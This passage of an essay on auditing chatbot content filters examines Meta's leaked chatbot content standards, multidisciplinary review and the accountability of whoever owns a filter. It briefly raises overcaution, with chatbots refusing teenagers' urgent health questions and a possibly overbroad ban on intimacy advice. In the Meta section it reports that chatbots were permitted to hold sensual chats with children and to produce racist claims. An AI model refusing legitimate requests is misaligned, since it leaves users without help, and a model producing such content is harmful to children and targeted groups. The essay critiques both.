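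Lawyers can turn a company's vague promise of cooperation into a duty to hand over data, but that duty needs to fall on the company that holds the data. New York's hiring law places duties on employers, while the companies that sell them hiring tools often hold the data. *Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves and colleagues, draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners working with the law, including people from law firms and others with backgrounds in software engineering, social statistics and occupational psychology. (According to a briefing on the study from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, there were 17 people in 15 interviews.) Some auditors could not get the data because of non-disclosure agreements, and one described having to be aggressive with a seller.

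Lawyers can also use their professional skills to keep auditors out. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of an audit company, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that many legal teams think they are safer if they don't know how much their models discriminate. Meredith Whittaker, a researcher who had criticised the industry, said lawyers would block internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability". These accounts come from critics and auditors, not lawyers, and a few interviews cannot establish how common the practice is. But companies do have an incentive to avoid audits, because one that learns its chatbot refuses urgent health questions and does nothing may find it harder to defend itself in court.

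Several of the practitioners whom Ojewale and colleagues interviewed described a gap in culture or communication between lawyers and engineers. One interviewee at a large technology company suggested dividing guidance into what a company must, should and could do. For the teenage health filter, the legal minimum might be that the chatbot must not flirt with a minor. More precise guidance could list the health questions it should answer, and a company that wanted to do more could offer details of local clinics.

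Ethicists can explain why a rule that protects one group may harm another, and can notice when a company has chosen a measure because it is convenient. But companies don't always follow their advice, as the OpenAI council found when it objected to erotica. In the 2022 survey, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the company did not make, and 28 of 43 said they could not get a commitment to fix problems within a set time. The survey covers auditors in general, so it doesn't prove that ethicists have less power than other reviewers.

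A former Meta executive who oversaw responsible innovation told a Tennessee jury that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had dismissed her concerns that image filters imitating cosmetic surgery could harm teenagers, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*. She also said that Meta's employees generally had good intentions about user safety. Her testimony is consistent with a company where employees raise the right concerns but are overruled.

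Social scientists study how people use a product and what happens to them afterwards. The evidence that companies involve them too late is indirect, because the studies describe when companies consulted users rather than when they hired social scientists. Kim and colleagues tried out their assurance method on two AI systems. They interviewed four people who had worked on a tool for tagging business documents and seven involved with a tool for allocating housing assistance, including three who would use it in their work. They also asked six experts about the method: a data scientist, three current or former directors and two company lawyers.

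The makers of the document tool did not properly consult its intended users when deciding what to build. A designer said the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for". Users disliked the tool in testing, and the company never deployed it. In the housing project, one intended user wanted to know how the tool would affect people who needed homes, but had no way to find out.

Early user research is not enough if nobody can turn it into changes. An internal auditor at a social media company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that nothing from design workshops full of sticky notes had ever reached the model, the code or the data. Social scientists can reduce this risk by describing their findings as specific cases that an engineer can test.

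All this research has limits as a guide to chatbot audits. Costanza-Chock and colleagues finished theirs before ChatGPT existed, Groves and colleagues studied hiring tools, and neither of the systems in the 2026 study was a content filter. Kim and colleagues also tested their own method, on a small scale. A comparison of two real filter audits, one by engineers alone and one by a mixed team, would show more directly what the other professions add.

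### The chatbot rules that Meta approved

On August 14, 2025, Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* revealed the contents of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training chatbots for Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

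*Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, a Reuters story published in full by Global News, describes Meta's standards for its chatbots. The standards made it acceptable to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A chatbot could tell a child they were attractive, but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The standards banned hate speech, with an exception that let a chatbot argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could also invent a story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the story was untrue.

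Other parts of the standards were stricter. The chatbot could not give definitive medical, legal or financial advice in words such as "I recommend". If a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, the standards suggested responding with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. The writers had clearly thought about unusual cases, so haste alone is not a very convincing explanation for the passages about children. But a reviewer could easily miss a few bad examples in 200 pages.

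Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and, after Reuters asked about it, removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He said Meta's policies prohibited sexualised content about children, but acknowledged that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Meta had not revised some other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to release the updated document.

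Meta also said that someone had added erroneous notes to the document, according to *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*. If the notes were added after the approvals, the lawyers and the ethicist may never have seen them, and Meta's main failure would be that people could change an approved rulebook without a new review. If the notes were already there, reviewers from several professions either missed the passages or accepted them.

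The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* describes the stricter limits Meta then placed on the topics its chatbots would discuss with teenagers, including romance. The later rule against intimacy advice may have gone further than it needed to. A teenager who asks how to refuse a partner's pressure for sex needs a different response from one who asks a chatbot to act as a partner. Without an audit, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta's chatbots treat the two requests differently.

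### Expertise, incentives or unclear responsibility?

Lack of expertise is the weakest explanation. No adult needs special training to see that a company's chatbot should not flirt with children, and Meta employed people who had recognised a closely related danger. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against the company. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that played characters under 18. Antigone Davis, head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block them.

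The approval may still have lacked the right experts. The reported list of approvers does not mention child safety staff, although the public policy staff could have included them. Lawyers may also have treated the rules as a question of legal risk, and that risk was unclear. Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar at Stanford, told Reuters that the law did not yet have answers about content a company's own chatbot produces, but that producing such material was clearly morally different from letting a user post it.

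The evidence about incentives is stronger. According to notes from a February 2024 meeting in the same filing, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to emphasise choice and "non-censorship". The next month, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls but that the AI group's leaders had resisted, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the chatbots. Reviewers who knew what the chief executive wanted may have been reluctant to insist on a stricter rule.

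The filing does not show that Zuckerberg asked for the passages about children, and it cites no messages or memos that he wrote. One message reports that he wanted to block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers and stop adults from using underage characters for romance. Meta says the state picked documents to create a misleading picture, and a party in a lawsuit has an obvious reason to do so.

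The known facts also fit a case of unclear responsibility, in which each department assumed that another had checked the examples about children. In the coverage of the case, Meta has blamed an error without naming anyone responsible for catching it. In his September 2025 *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots*, Senator Edward Markey asked how the company had produced and approved the document.

Incentives and unclear responsibility could have worked together. If no one was clearly responsible for the rule, no one had to defend it, and staff who preferred looser rules would have met less resistance. The public record does not show how much each factor contributed, who wrote the passages, when they were added, what each approver read or whether anyone objected. It also does not show how often the rules led a chatbot to flirt with a child. A dated version history with each reviewer's comments would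 answer most of these questions.

In the New Mexico case, a jury awarded $375 million after finding that Meta had hidden the extent of the mental health harm its apps caused, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. In August 2026 a judge ordered the company to pay a further $567 million for treatment and prevention, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). Those findings about the apps do not show who was responsible for a passage in the chatbot rules.

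### Shared sign-off or one accountable owner

Shared sign-off should catch more mistakes, but it can catch fewer if reviewers rely on one another. Suppose each of four reviewers has an independent 70% chance of noticing a bad rule. All four will miss it less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴). If each reads quickly because three others are also checking, and the chance falls to 20%, all four will miss it about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). One careful reader with an 80% chance would miss it only 20% of the time. Reviewers who all want to please the same chief executive may also stay silent about the same problem, so their chances are not fully independent.

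When a decision has a single owner, everyone knows who is responsible for it. Schuett and colleagues mention a chief risk officer as a possible "single point of accountability" for a company's risks. For a filter, the role would need to be defined carefully, because an executive whose only task is to prevent harm has little reason to worry about unanswered health questions, and one whose bonus depends on growth may approve almost anything. The owner of the teenage health policy should answer for both misses and false blocks.

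The owner still needs reviewers, and each should answer a specific question in writing. A child safety specialist could state whether a rule might expose a child to harm. The lawyer would cover legal duties, the engineer would test whether a classifier can apply the rule, and the ethicist would identify who would be worse off under it. The owner could overrule any of them but would have to record why, and the auditor could read that record. Under this process, a named child safety reviewer would have had to approve or reject the passages about children in Meta's standards, and any later change to those passages would have needed a new review.

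This arrangement would not stop a chief executive determined to loosen the rules, since the owner would still be an employee. It would at least leave evidence of who objected and who overruled them. A right to take serious disagreements to the company's directors would give the owner somewhat more protection.

The people who check a rule should also be separate from those who helped to write it. The interviewees in New York prepared companies for audits, carried out audits, advised on how to fix problems, or certified that others had done the audit properly. Several did more than one of these jobs. One told Groves and colleagues that working closely with clients on their data made the audit better, while others thought that anyone who gives advice is no longer an independent auditor. Both views have merit, and a company can get the benefit of each by hiring one person to advise and another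 to audit.

The company should also assign responsibility for a filter to a post, with a written handover, rather than to whoever launched it, so that someone remains responsible when staff change. The housing project that Kim and colleagues examined had gone through three versions of its team, and people struggled to answer questions about decisions made long before.

### What teenagers can add

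The people whose questions the chatbot refuses are not among these professionals. Yet only 19 of the 46 auditors in the 2022 survey said it was critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, and only two provided documents showing that they had done so. Confidentiality agreements may have prevented others from sharing theirs. Ojewale and colleagues' collection of tools included 75 statements of principles but only six methods for setting standards with the people affected.

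Auditors may also have paying clients whose interests differ from those of users. One person who worked with New York's law said that job candidates and companies had very different needs, and that it was not their job to satisfy both at once. A team paid by a chatbot company could easily take the same view of teenage users, which is a reason to write teenagers' involvement into the contract.

Involving teenagers badly can be worse than not involving them. Several practitioners in the 2024 study warned against using people for show or without fair pay. Professional language is another obstacle. A user of the housing tool doubted that people in need of homes would understand the researchers' interview questions at all, and Kim and colleagues did not interview any of those people. A 15-year-old would probably have similar trouble with a question about whether a filter is "proportionate".

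It would be more useful to pay a varied group of teenagers to say what they would ask, and what they would do if the chatbot refused. They should not have to read disturbing material or reveal their medical histories. The team would also need to consider consent, because always requiring a parent's permission would leave out some of the teenagers who most need a private answer. Doctors should still judge whether an answer is medically safe, and the policy owner should still be accountable for the rule.

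Teenagers could notice failures that adults would count as successes. Suppose the chatbot answers a question about violence at home by advising the user to speak to a parent. A labeller might mark this as helpful, but a teenager could point out that the parent may be the violent one. The social scientist could then write 20 questions in which home is not safe, and the engineer could add them to the prompt panel for every later round.
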